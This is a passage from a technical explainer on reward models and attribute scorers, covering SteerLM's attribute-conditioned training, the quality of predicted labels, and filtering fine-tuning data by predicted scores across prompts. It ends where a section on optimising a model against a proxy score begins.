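A profile of high correctness and low coherence suggests a response that is accurate but hard to follow or repetitive. The profile is a reason to read the response, but it isn't reliable enough to serve as a diagnosis. HelpSteer2 gives a scorer few incoherent responses of any kind to train on, and its raters agreed less about coherence than about correctness. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model may do worse on combinations of attributes that are rare in the data. Low coherence can also be easy to miss, because a score of 3 looks good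 on a scale that ends at 4 but is about one standard deviation below the average rating.

The reverse profile, high coherence and low correctness, is easier to interpret because a clear response can easily be wrong. In the guidelines, an example response that blames eczema on a tainted body and soul is rated 3 for coherence and 0 for correctness. A high correctness score is less informative when errors are hard to spot. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward chose the correct response in about 60% of *RM-Bench*'s maths and code comparisons, not far above chance.

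Users can check whether a scorer separates two attributes by changing one quality at a time in their own material. If they shuffle the sentences of a good response, the coherence score should fall much further than the correctness score. If they change only one important fact, the correctness score should fall and the coherence score should hardly move.

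## Labelling training data and steering a model with predicted attributes

With SteerLM, Dong and colleagues wanted to get the benefits of reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning alone, using a scorer's predictions as labels.

### The four steps of SteerLM

The first step trains the scorer, which writes its seven ratings as digits from 0 to 9.

In the second step, the scorer labels other data with the likeliest digit for each attribute:

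label = the digit v with the highest P(v | prompt, response, labels so far)

Most of the newly labelled conversations came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that records preferences but has no attribute ratings. Dong and colleagues also relabelled Open Assistant's 48,800 conversations, replacing the volunteers' ratings with predictions from a scorer trained on those same ratings.

The third step is attribute-conditioned fine-tuning. It starts from a fresh copy of the base model and puts the ratings before the response instead of after it:

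loss = −Σ log P(next token of the response | prompt, attribute values, response so far)

A bad response can stay in the training data, because the model learns to write it only when the quality label is low. If the scorer gives the friendly but wrong answer about bread a 3 for quality, the model learns to associate answers like this with a 3. But if the scorer mistakenly gives it a 9, the model learns to write confident errors when a user asks for the best quality.

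In the fourth step, the model generated its own training data. Dong and colleagues sampled at random from all the combinations of attribute values in the data that had a quality of 9. The model wrote several responses to each training prompt with the sampled values as targets, and the scorer rated the responses. A second round of fine-tuning then used the same loss, with the predicted values in place of the requested ones. For example, if the model was asked for a quality of 9 but the scorer rated the response 6, the model was trained on that response as an example of quality 6.

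The scorer doesn't have to run during fine-tuning, so the method needs less compute than reinforcement learning. In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues report that their reinforcement learning baseline used five times as much compute as SteerLM.

### What each step added

Dong and colleagues added the parts one at a time and compared each model with ChatGPT 3.5 on 80 questions. GPT-4 saw both answers to a question and scored each from 1 to 10, so the maximum total was 800. The researchers showed it the answers in both orders and averaged the scores.

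| Training | Model's marks | ChatGPT's marks | Model as % of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant without attributes | 528.50 | 663.50 | 79.7 |
| + human labels | 619.50 | 644.00 | 96.2 |
| + high-quality examples | 634.75 | 646.75 | 98.1 |
| + predicted labels | 649.75 | 632.50 | 102.7 |
| + more datasets | 646.00 | 623.25 | 103.7 |
| + sampling and retraining | 655.75 | 629.25 | 104.2 |

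Human labels account for most of the improvement. The model in the first row was trained to imitate every reply in Open Assistant, good or bad, so it was a weak baseline. Leaving out the bad replies might have helped almost as much. Guanaco 65B, which was trained only on Open Assistant's best replies, reached 102.4% in the same test, although it was also larger and had a different base model.

The later gains are small and depend partly on ChatGPT's marks, which changed from row to row even though its answers presumably did not. When the researchers added more datasets, their own model's marks fell by 3.75, and the percentage rose only because ChatGPT's fell by 9.25. GPT-4 marks the two answers side by side, so better answers from the researchers' model could lower ChatGPT's marks, but the rise is not evidence that those answers improved in absolute terms. The last step added half a percentage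 point, and Wang and colleagues later dropped it from HelpSteer's version because it brought "minimal gains".

### Do predicted labels beat human ones?

Replacing human labels with predicted ones raised the result from 98.1% to 102.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to noise in the human ratings, as some volunteers misread the instructions and some were stricter than others. The scorer has no information about who rated a response, so its prediction reflects how people tend to rate responses of that kind.

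This argument is sound in principle. It follows from the formula for the accuracy ceiling that the prediction is the more accurate label when:

correlation between predictions and held-out ratings > reliability of those ratings

A scorer would need a correlation above 0.62 to improve on one person's helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2, and above 0.83 to improve on an average of three. Predictions could quite easily improve on single, careless ratings but would struggle to improve on careful averages. Dong and colleagues report neither their scorer's correlation nor the reliability of Open Assistant's ratings, so we can't check whether their scorer's labels improve on those ratings.

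The scorer had also been trained on the ratings it was replacing, for up to five passes. It may have memorised some of them, errors included, although the researchers limited this by keeping the version that did best on held-out data. Any memorised ratings would have stayed the same after relabelling, which would have reduced the gain from it.

A more serious problem is that the judge, GPT-4, favours long answers with varied vocabulary, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. If the scorer also tends to rate longer replies higher, its 9s will track length more consistently than human 9s did, and a model trained on its labels will write longer answers. The final model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's. Dong and colleagues don't give lengths for the intermediate models, so we can't tell whether switching to predicted labels made answers longer.

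Twelve volunteers also ranked answers from ChatGPT, Guanaco and the final SteerLM model. Their rankings imply that SteerLM would beat ChatGPT 59% of the time, so human judgements as well as GPT-4's support its overall result. But the 95% intervals around the two models' ratings overlap, and the volunteers did not compare a model trained on human labels with one trained on predicted labels.

Eighty questions is also a small sample for measuring a difference this small. The switch moved the gap between the two models by 29.25 marks, or 0.37 per question. If that change had a standard deviation of 2 marks across questions, which is only a guess, the standard error of the per-question average would be 0.22. GPT-4's marks were stable to within 0.2 percentage points when it judged the same answers again, but that doesn't measure how much the result depends on the choice of questions or varies between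 training runs.

The ablation by Dong and colleagues is fair evidence that predicted labels worked at least as well as human ones for training, but it doesn't establish that noise was the reason. A simple, direct check would be to have several new people rate the replies whose human and predicted labels disagree and see which label was closer to the new ratings, but Dong and colleagues did not do this.

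### Labels for attributes that nobody rated

Open Assistant's volunteers never rated correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity, so a developer who wants these labels has to predict them. In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues trained two Llama 2 70B models on the same Open Assistant responses, one with nine predicted labels per response and one with none. The labels raised the score from 6.29 to 7.54 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10, but average response length also rose from 604 to 1,193 characters. The increase from 0.493 to 0.561 on TruthfulQA is better evidence that the labels helped, because that benchmark measures how much probability a model gives to true answers and doesn't use a judge.

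The researchers then left out one attribute at a time. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for another language model to predict. The researchers used low perplexity as a sign of coherence. Reading grade is the US school year the text is suitable for.

| Label removed | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Perplexity | Reading grade | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
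| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 3.07 | 8.57 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 3.01 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 2.97 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 2.87 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 3.72 | 8.33 | 1,022 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that removing a label hurts the corresponding measure. This is convincing for complexity and verbosity, because removing complexity lowered the reading grade most and removing verbosity shortened responses most. It is much less convincing for correctness, because removing that label lowered the TruthfulQA score less than removing coherence, complexity or verbosity did. Similarly, removing coherence harmed perplexity less than removing helpfulness, correctness or verbosity did. These results fit the pattern in the human ratings, where correctness nearly coincides with helpfulness while complexity and verbosity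 are more distinct. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs.

### What steering changed

To test control over toxicity, Dong and colleagues took the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies. They varied the toxicity setting and scored the responses with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector whose scores run from 0 to 1:

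| Toxicity setting | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average measured toxicity | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.066 |

Toxicity rose at every step, so the setting had an effect in the right direction, but the effect was small. Moving from the lowest setting to the highest added only 0.04 to the average, and more than half of that came with the first step to 3. The paper doesn't report the spread, so the average could include a few very toxic responses among many mild ones.

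The evidence for humour comes from two prompts, and nobody rated whether the responses were funny. When asked for a joke, the model told one at a humour setting of 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings, added a quip about brushing your teeth at 6, and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9. These examples suggest that the setting changed the tone. The first also shows that the setting could override a direct request, since a user who asks for a joke presumably wants one at any setting.

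Both versions of the method set humour to 0 by default. In their main comparison, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and every other attribute to 0. In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues set creativity, humour and toxicity to 0 and every other attribute to 4. In ordinary use, the humour scorer therefore mainly identified responses without humour.

Style was easier to control, at least for length. Raising HelpSteer's verbosity setting increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising its complexity setting moved the reading grade only from 8.5 to 9.1. The meaning of a setting also depends on the data that defined it. When Wang and colleagues moved to HelpSteer2, whose responses are about three times as long as HelpSteer's, they lowered the defaults for complexity and verbosity from 4 to 2 because this produced better responses.

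Newer models can follow such settings without special training. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three ordinary instruction-following models for text at five levels of humour and had GPT-4.1 rank the results. For stories, the rank correlation between the requested and judged levels was 0.81 for Llama, 0.95 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen. When the prompt also asked for a random level of persuasiveness, the correlations fell to 0.33, 0.74 and 0.88. SteerLM's tests varied one attribute at a time, so they don't show whether attribute-conditioned training would avoid this interference.

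### SteerLM 2.0 and Bayes' rule

Nothing in attribute-conditioned fine-tuning checks that a response written for a 4 would actually score 4. SteerLM 2.0, the method from *HelpSteer2*, adds this check. It uses Bayes' rule to define how often an ideal model would write each response:

P(response | attributes, prompt) ∝ P(attributes | prompt, response) × P(response | prompt)

The first factor is the probability that the scorer gives the response the requested ratings. The researchers calculated this by turning each prediction into a Beta distribution. The second factor is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes the response. An ideal response therefore fits the requested ratings and is something the ordinary model might plausibly write.

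Nobody can list every possible response, so the method samples some from the existing SteerLM model and corrects for how often that model writes them:

weight = P(attributes | prompt, response) × P(response | prompt) / P_SteerLM(response | attributes, prompt)

Here is an invented example with three answers to the bread question, where the user asks for top ratings. Real responses have far smaller probabilities.

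| Answer | Ordinary model | Fits the ratings | SteerLM model | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Friendly but wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| Accurate but rambling | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Training compares each share w with a baseline b, and changes the model's parameters in proportion to:

Σ (w − b) × gradient of log P_new(response | attributes, prompt)

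The baseline is the share that a response would get if its weight were P_new / P_SteerLM. The new model starts as a copy of the SteerLM model, so every response starts with the same baseline, here one third. The short, accurate answer has a weight above its baseline, so training makes it more likely and the other two less likely. As the new model changes, the baselines move towards the weights, and when they match, there is nothing left to correct. NVIDIA's *SteerLM 2.0*, a guide to the software, therefore requires three stored log-probabilities for each sample, one for each factor in the weight.

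The weights are very sensitive to the scorer's predictions. When the requested helpfulness is 4, a response with a predicted rating of 3.5 gets more than nine times the weight of one with a predicted 3, other things being equal and assuming the cutoffs between ratings fall halfway. An error of half a point in the prediction can therefore decide which response the model learns from.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would aim for the same target distribution if the score were log P(attributes | prompt, response) and β were 1. SteerLM 2.0 can therefore be used to optimise for the predicted ratings as well as to steer a model. Wang and colleagues used it mainly to optimise, training for a single target with helpfulness, correctness and coherence set to 4 and the two style attributes set to 2. Each of two rounds used ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts.

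They compared the results with plain fine-tuning on the same data. AlpacaEval measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's responses to a reference model's, and the length-controlled version adjusts for differences in length. Arena Hard is a similar test with harder questions, many of them about code.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (standard error) | Arena Hard | TruthfulQA |
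|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.96 | 32.9 (1.4) | 39.6 | 0.603 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1 (1.4) | 39.3 | 0.592 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 8.24 | 31.1 (1.4) | 38.8 | 0.591 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 29.9 (1.4) | 39.1 | 0.591 |

MT-Bench rose by 0.32, but two-thirds of that gain came from the original SteerLM. The researchers also used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, so the reported scores probably include some luck, and they give no error for them. The other three measures fell slightly. AlpacaEval fell by 2.9 points, about 1.5 times the drop's standard error of 1.9 if the errors of the two results are independent. Chance could easily produce a drop of that size, although a paired comparison might be more precise because both models answered the same prompts. The drop on Arena Hard is well within the reported error. The case for SteerLM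 2.0 therefore rests on MT-Bench alone. The paper doesn't report whether SteerLM 2.0's responses matched the requested attributes more closely, which was the purpose of the change.

Predicted labels helped far more when the training data were uneven in quality. The data in the table came mostly from strong language models, so there were few bad responses to label. When Wang and colleagues used only Open Assistant, SteerLM raised MT-Bench from 6.75 to 7.44, length-controlled AlpacaEval from 13.9 to 20.9 and Arena Hard from 9.8 to 19.2. The AlpacaEval gain is about five times its standard error. The scorer was trained on HelpSteer2, not Open Assistant, so this is also the best evidence that a scorer's labels are useful on data whose ratings it was not trained on.

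### Attribute-conditioned training in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA appears to have stopped developing SteerLM. The toolkit that implemented it has not been actively maintained since 15 May 2025, according to a notice on ecosyste.ms' *nemo-aligner* page that directs users to a newer library. NVIDIA's *NeMo RL Documentation* lists several kinds of reinforcement learning and distillation among that library's methods, but not SteerLM.

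NVIDIA's recent models follow the same trend. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement as text, and argues that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning, the first on tasks with checkable answers and the last on human feedback. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA released a generative reward model along with the language model. Attribute labels are no longer a prominent part of the company's published methods, though some people there may still use them.

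Related methods for language models now tend to use other signals. The system in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) puts the desired balance between objectives into the prompt, as SteerLM did with attributes, but trains the model by reinforcement learning on a weighted reward. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) label pretraining text with 844 groups of features, such as topics and styles, extracted from another model's internal activity, so the labels don't predict human ratings. The labels reach the model through a separate channel that the text cannot alter, which made steering harder to undo with adversarial prompts.

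The original method is more clearly still in use in image generation. In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) gave every training image seven predicted scores, for qualities such as beauty and fit to the caption, and trained an image generator to match them. The generator's result on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for, rose from 52 to 57. A generator trained on the beauty score alone made images that scored higher for beauty, but its GenEval result fell to 33. Users of the seven-score model could also adjust the balance between the scores after training. In a version trained partly on synthetic captions, lowering the requested beauty from 1 to 0.625 raised GenEval from 68 to 75. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) tried the method on a different dataset and also found an improvement, though a smaller one.

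Robotics researchers use a simpler version with one label. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a model to predict how close a robot was to finishing its task, then used it to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected. They trained the robot's control model on all the labelled actions and, at run time, asked it for better-than-expected ones. Together with practice on real robots and human corrections, this more than doubled the rate of work on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso. *ALIGN* (2026) continues this line of work. Researchers can eventually check predicted progress against the task's outcome, but they can check a predicted humour rating only by asking people.

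## Filtering a dataset by predicted score

Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning can keep a bad response in the training data because a low label marks it as bad. Filtering removes the response, so it matters which responses the developer compares with each other.

Suppose a developer has four responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Best-of-4 keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt, while pooled selection might keep the top 30% of all 40,000 responses. Pooled selection can keep all four responses to one prompt and none to another, which is sensible if the first prompt's responses are all good and the second's are all bad. But this works only if scores are roughly comparable across prompts.

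### A constant that leaves the pairwise loss unchanged

Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt alone. Adding it gives a new score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels out:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so it is the same for r and r′. Both also rank the responses to each prompt in the same order, so they give the same pair accuracy and best-of-n choice. Pairwise training therefore does not favor r over r′, however much c(x) varies between prompts.

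Squared error does give a reason. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error for one prompt into two parts:

average squared error = average of (e − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Here e is the score minus the human rating for one response, and ē is the average of e over all the responses to the prompt. The first part measures errors in the gaps between responses, and adding a constant c to the scores doesn't change it. The second part compares the prompt's average score, r̄, with its average rating, h̄. Adding c changes this part to (r̄ + c − h̄)², which is smallest when the shifted average score, r̄ + c, equals the average rating.

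In this invented example, the constant is 2 for the bread question and 0 for a request to draft a letter:

| | Human rating | Original score | Score with constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread, accurate response | 4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Bread, friendly but wrong response | 1 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Letter, clear response | 3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Letter, vague response | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Average pairwise loss | | 0.26 | 0.26 |
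| Average squared error | | 0.21 | 2.51 |

If the developer keeps the two responses with the highest original scores, they are the accurate answer about bread and the clear letter, and their average rating is 3.5. With the constant, the scores still put both pairs in the right order, but the top two are both answers about bread, including the wrong one, and the average rating falls to 2.5.

### The advice to filter with regression scorers

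Wang and colleagues used this argument in *HelpSteer2* to claim that regression scorers have an advantage over pairwise models, because a response scored 4 on one prompt is better than one scored 2 on another, which a pairwise model's scores don't guarantee.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues recommended regression scorers for filtering fine-tuning data because a developer can either set an absolute threshold or keep the highest-scoring of, say, 10 responses to the same prompt. They argued that pairwise models allow only the second method. With their best pairwise model, for example, a RewardBench response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one.

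The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't fully justify the advice. The pairwise loss allows an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, but training doesn't necessarily produce one. The same network scores responses to every prompt, so a feature that lowers the score of a bad response to one prompt, such as a failure to answer the question, may lower scores on other prompts too. Squared error corrects the average score only on prompts in the training data. A regression scorer can still score responses to a new kind of prompt too high or too low, so a response it scores 4 isn't always better than one it scores 2.

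### Training with and without prompt averages

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much the prompt averages matter by training otherwise identical scorers with three versions of the loss. They used Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and HelpSteer's ratings of four responses to each of 5,239 prompts. One version used both parts of the squared error. Another kept both parts but shuffled the average ratings among the prompts, to check whether any benefit came from the correct averages or merely from having a second part. The last used only the first part.

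The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points. Each scorer then selected the top 30% of 4,492 responses to 1,123 new prompts:

| Training target | Average rating of kept responses, 1.7B | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Average rating of kept responses, 0.6B | Pair accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled averages | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
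| No averages | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

Training on the correct averages raised the average rating of the kept responses by 0.118 points for the larger model and 0.095 for the smaller one, compared with training without averages. The difference was positive in all five pairs of runs at both sizes. Yet the scorers trained without averages had the highest pair accuracy, so a developer who chose a scorer by pair accuracy would have picked a worse filter.

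Selection could raise the average rating by at most 0.96, from 2.85 with random selection to 3.81 with selection by the human ratings themselves, so a gain of about 0.1 is more significant than it looks on a scale from 0 to 4. The larger scorer achieved 52% of the possible increase with the correct averages and 39% without them. No scorer could be expected to achieve all of it, since each HelpSteer rating is one person's opinion and includes that person's errors.

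A second experiment compared regression with ordinary pairwise training on the same 6,667 pairs of HelpSteer2 responses. Each 1.7-billion-parameter scorer then selected 30% of the responses in HelpSteer's validation data. The average rating was 3.22 for the regression scorer's selection and 3.04 for the pairwise scorer's, a gap of 0.18 points. When the scorers picked the best of four responses to each prompt, the gap was only 0.016 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This is good evidence for the advice in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, because the type of training made a clear difference when the scorers compared responses across prompts but little difference when they compared responses to the same prompt.

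The second experiment isolates the effect of the averages less well. The scorer with correct averages also ranked pairs best this time, at 68.1%, against 66.4% with shuffled averages and 65.0% with none, so part of its advantage in filtering may come from better ranking. The researchers also tuned the training settings for the correct version and reused them for the versions with shuffled or missing averages, while the pairwise scorer was tuned separately.

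### How well released models filter

Larger models trained on more data gave a less clear result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six released reward models on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, again keeping the top 30%. They used only the helpfulness score from the attribute scorers. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83. The last column of the table shows the effect of removing each prompt's average score, a test described below.

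| Model | Type | Trained on HelpSteer | Average rating of kept responses | Change without prompt averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | Attribute | Yes | 3.33 | −0.13 |
| DPA, 7B | Attribute | Yes | 3.31 | −0.07 |
| Lou and colleagues, 8B | Attribute | No | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | Pairwise | Possibly | 3.27 | −0.33 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | Pairwise | No | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | Pairwise | No | 3.20 | −0.15 |

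All three pairwise models did much better than chance, which contradicts the strict version of the advice, that such models can't filter across prompts. The attribute scorers rank higher, but the top two had trained on HelpSteer ratings, which helps them predict more ratings from the same project. Lou and colleagues' scorer had not, and it beat the best pairwise model by only 0.01 points. This comparison isn't fully controlled either, because Lou and colleagues' scorer and Skywork's Llama model had both trained on HelpSteer2, and Skywork selected training examples for its V2 models from data that included HelpSteer.

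General language models did about as well without any training on these ratings. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated each response ten times, and the responses with the highest averages had human ratings of 3.26 for Haiku and 3.23 for Sonnet. The choice between regression and pairwise training therefore matters when the model and data are the same, but among released models it seems to matter no more than their other differences.

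A high benchmark score also doesn't reliably predict how well a scorer filters. In a comparison of nine scorers, the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy selected responses rated at least 0.04 points lower than those the best filter selected.

### Removing each prompt's average score

If the differences between prompts were only noise, subtracting them should improve the selection. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write 12 extra responses to each prompt. They averaged a reward model's scores for these responses and subtracted that average from its scores for the original four. This correction, called reference centring, doesn't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked.

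It made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The loss equals the share of the selection that changed, multiplied by the difference in rating between the new responses and those they replaced. For Skywork's V2 model, half the selection changed, and the average rating of the exchanged responses fell from 3.31 to 2.65:

0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33

Centring hurts because some prompts received better responses than others. About 26% of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings lies between prompts, and the models' average scores partly reflected those differences. After centring, the models selected 29 to 102 fewer responses, out of 454 in total, from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated responses.

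The result doesn't depend entirely on human ratings. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow precise instructions, centring reduced the share of selected responses that passed by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. On a set of news summaries, centring reduced the amount of important content for five of the six models and barely changed it for the sixth. The size of the loss varied with which models wrote the extra responses.

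Centring removes useful information, but the original scores are also far from ideal. If each model kept its own ranking within every prompt but the 454 places were divided among the prompts as well as possible, the average rating of the selected responses would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would add only another 0.035 to 0.055. Both estimates are too high because the calculation treats each human rating as exact. They still suggest that the main weakness in pooled selection is comparing responses to different prompts, which pair accuracy doesn't measure.

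### Using a threshold on new data

Regression scorers are supposed to add the option of filtering by an absolute threshold, so a threshold should keep its meaning on new data. For each model, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46% to 60% of responses for five of the six models, and about 32% for Skywork's Llama model. The share of responses kept increased most for the three attribute scorers.

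Some of this increase may be justified. HelpSteer2's average helpfulness rating is only 0.08 points higher than HelpSteer's, but its ratings are more spread out, so more of its responses could deserve high scores. Although the thresholds let through much more data, the average ratings of the responses that passed stayed fairly steady, at 3.19 to 3.39 compared with 3.17 to 3.38 in the data the researchers used to set the thresholds.

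They also let through more bad responses. On the original half of HelpSteer, no more than 3.1% of the kept responses were rated below 2, compared with between 3.4% and 8.5% on HelpSteer2. A developer who needs a certain amount of data should keep a fixed fraction of the responses instead of setting a threshold. One who needs a minimum quality should have people rate a sample of the responses just above the threshold on each new dataset.

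### What filtering does to the mix of prompts

Best-of-n keeps one response to every prompt, even when all the responses to a prompt are bad. Pooled selection avoids this, but it can change which subjects and tasks the training data cover. The size of the change depends on how much scores vary between prompts.

Predicted scores depend more on the prompt than human ratings do. In HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores, but almost none of the variation in people's helpfulness ratings. In HelpSteer, the figures are 45% to 65% for 18 scorers and 26% for people. Random errors by raters add variation within prompts and so lower the human figure. Correcting for them would raise it to between 32% and 55% in HelpSteer, depending on how reliable the ratings are, but leave it close to zero in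 HelpSteer2. There, the contractors rated two responses one after the other and may have exaggerated the contrast between them, which would also lower the human figure. The difference between models and people is therefore real, but may overstate the models' errors.

Filtering by predicted score could distort a dataset's mix of prompt lengths. When the researchers split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half, all 17 models they tested scored responses in the longer half lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings were only 0.05 lower, which could easily be chance. When multi-turn conversations were included, most of which fell in the longer half, the models' difference grew to between 0.21 and 0.73, while the human difference was 0.06.

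If the scores in each half follow a bell curve and the developer keeps the top 30%, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations means that the longer prompts supply roughly 39% of the kept responses instead of 50%. With a difference of 0.73, they supply about 28%. A language model would then be trained on fewer long requests and follow-up questions, although people did not rate the responses to them much lower. The developer could set a separate quota for long prompts, but this would lower average quality somewhat if the responses to them really are worse.

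The effect also depends on the attribute. This table gives the share of variation in human ratings that lies between prompts:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 24% | 2% |
| Correctness | 29% | 7% |
| Coherence | 30% | 8% |
| Complexity | 68% | 64% |
| Verbosity | 46% | 0% |

About two-thirds of the variation in complexity is between prompts in both datasets, presumably because a question about tax law calls for more expert language than a request for a birthday message. Filtering for high complexity will therefore mostly select for certain kinds of prompts. Comparing responses to the same prompt would be a better way to get more complex answers to the same range of questions.

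### How developers filter in practice

Developers who filter a model's own output usually call it rejection sampling. As Lambert describes it, they sample several responses to each prompt, rank them with a reward model and fine-tune the original model on the best ones. Some keep only one response per prompt. Lambert notes that developers publish little about how they choose the prompts and the reward model, so it is often unclear whether they compare scores within prompts or across them.

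*Helios* (2025), which presents a language model for the energy industry, describes a typical approach. The developers trained a pairwise reward model, used it to rank candidate answers and fine-tuned the language model on the top few. A pairwise model suits this task as long as it only ranks answers to the same question.

*FineInstructions* (2026) applies one score threshold across all prompts. It turns documents like those used in pre-training into instructions and answers, then keeps the pairs that a small judge model scores at least 4 out of 5. The judge also removes badly formed instructions and answers with no basis in the source document. Here the developer wants the scores to reflect differences between prompts as well, because a badly formed instruction is useless with any answer.

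*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, averages a judge model's scores for attributes such as helpfulness, creativity and coherence, then applies a threshold to the average. It keeps a pair of preferred and rejected responses only if the preferred one reaches the threshold and the rejected one falls below it. With the threshold of 0.7 in its example settings, a pair with scores of 0.72 and 0.68 would pass, but a pair with 0.95 and 0.75 would not, although its gap is five times as large. The constant c(x) can therefore affect which pairs are kept, even when later training only compares responses to the same prompt.

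### Whether filtering improves the trained model

A higher average rating in the training data is useful only if it leads to a better language model. *3DCodeFactory* (2026) found a clear benefit from filtering in a specialised field, training agents to build 3D scenes with code. The researchers scored recorded attempts against a rubric and fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on those that passed. The model's score on the BlenderWorld benchmark rose from 53.0 to 70.1, compared with 63.9 after fine-tuning on randomly chosen attempts. The benefit was larger for a weaker 9-billion-parameter model, whose average over three benchmarks was 56.3 with filtering and 49.2 without.

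Reviewers who weren't shown the filter's decisions judged 87.2% of the attempts it rejected to be defective, and the filter rejected 91.1% of the defective attempts. A broken 3D scene is probably easier to recognise than an unhelpful answer, so filters based on predicted helpfulness may perform worse.

*Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) kept the 57.1% of its 357,300 training samples that scored at least 0.5 on an automatic measure of quality. The model trained on them did no better than the starting model on three benchmarks and part of a fourth. This filtering treated samples that barely passed the same as excellent ones. Training that instead gave high-scoring samples more weight did better on every measure.

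Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether better selection across prompts improved training but detected no benefit. They filtered a set of training data twice, once by a reward model's original scores and once by its centred scores, keeping 30% each time. The two selections shared a little under half their examples. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. Comparisons by two judge models favoured neither trained model.

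The test was too weak to rule out a benefit. The trained models beat the model they started from in only 50% to 51% of comparisons, so training on either selection had no detectable effect. The judges were also unreliable. When the two responses swapped places, one judge gave the same verdict on only 22% to 27% of prompts, and the other on 8% to 12%.

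## What happens when a model is optimised against the score

Filtering selects from existing responses, best-of-n selects from newly sampled ones, and reinforcement learning changes the model until it writes responses it would rarely have written before. As a developer optimises harder, a scorer's accuracy on ordinary responses becomes less informative about the result.

### What selection alone does

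Suppose that proxy scores and true quality both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.6. Here, quality means the average rating that a very large number of people would give. If we measure both in standard deviations, the expected result of selecting by score is:

gain in quality = correlation × gain in proxy score

| Selection | Gain in proxy score | Gain in quality | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
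| Keep the top 30% | 1.16 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Best of 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |

The shortfall grows with harder selection, but so does quality. Gao and colleagues give the same result for a proxy that equals quality plus an independent, normally distributed error:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

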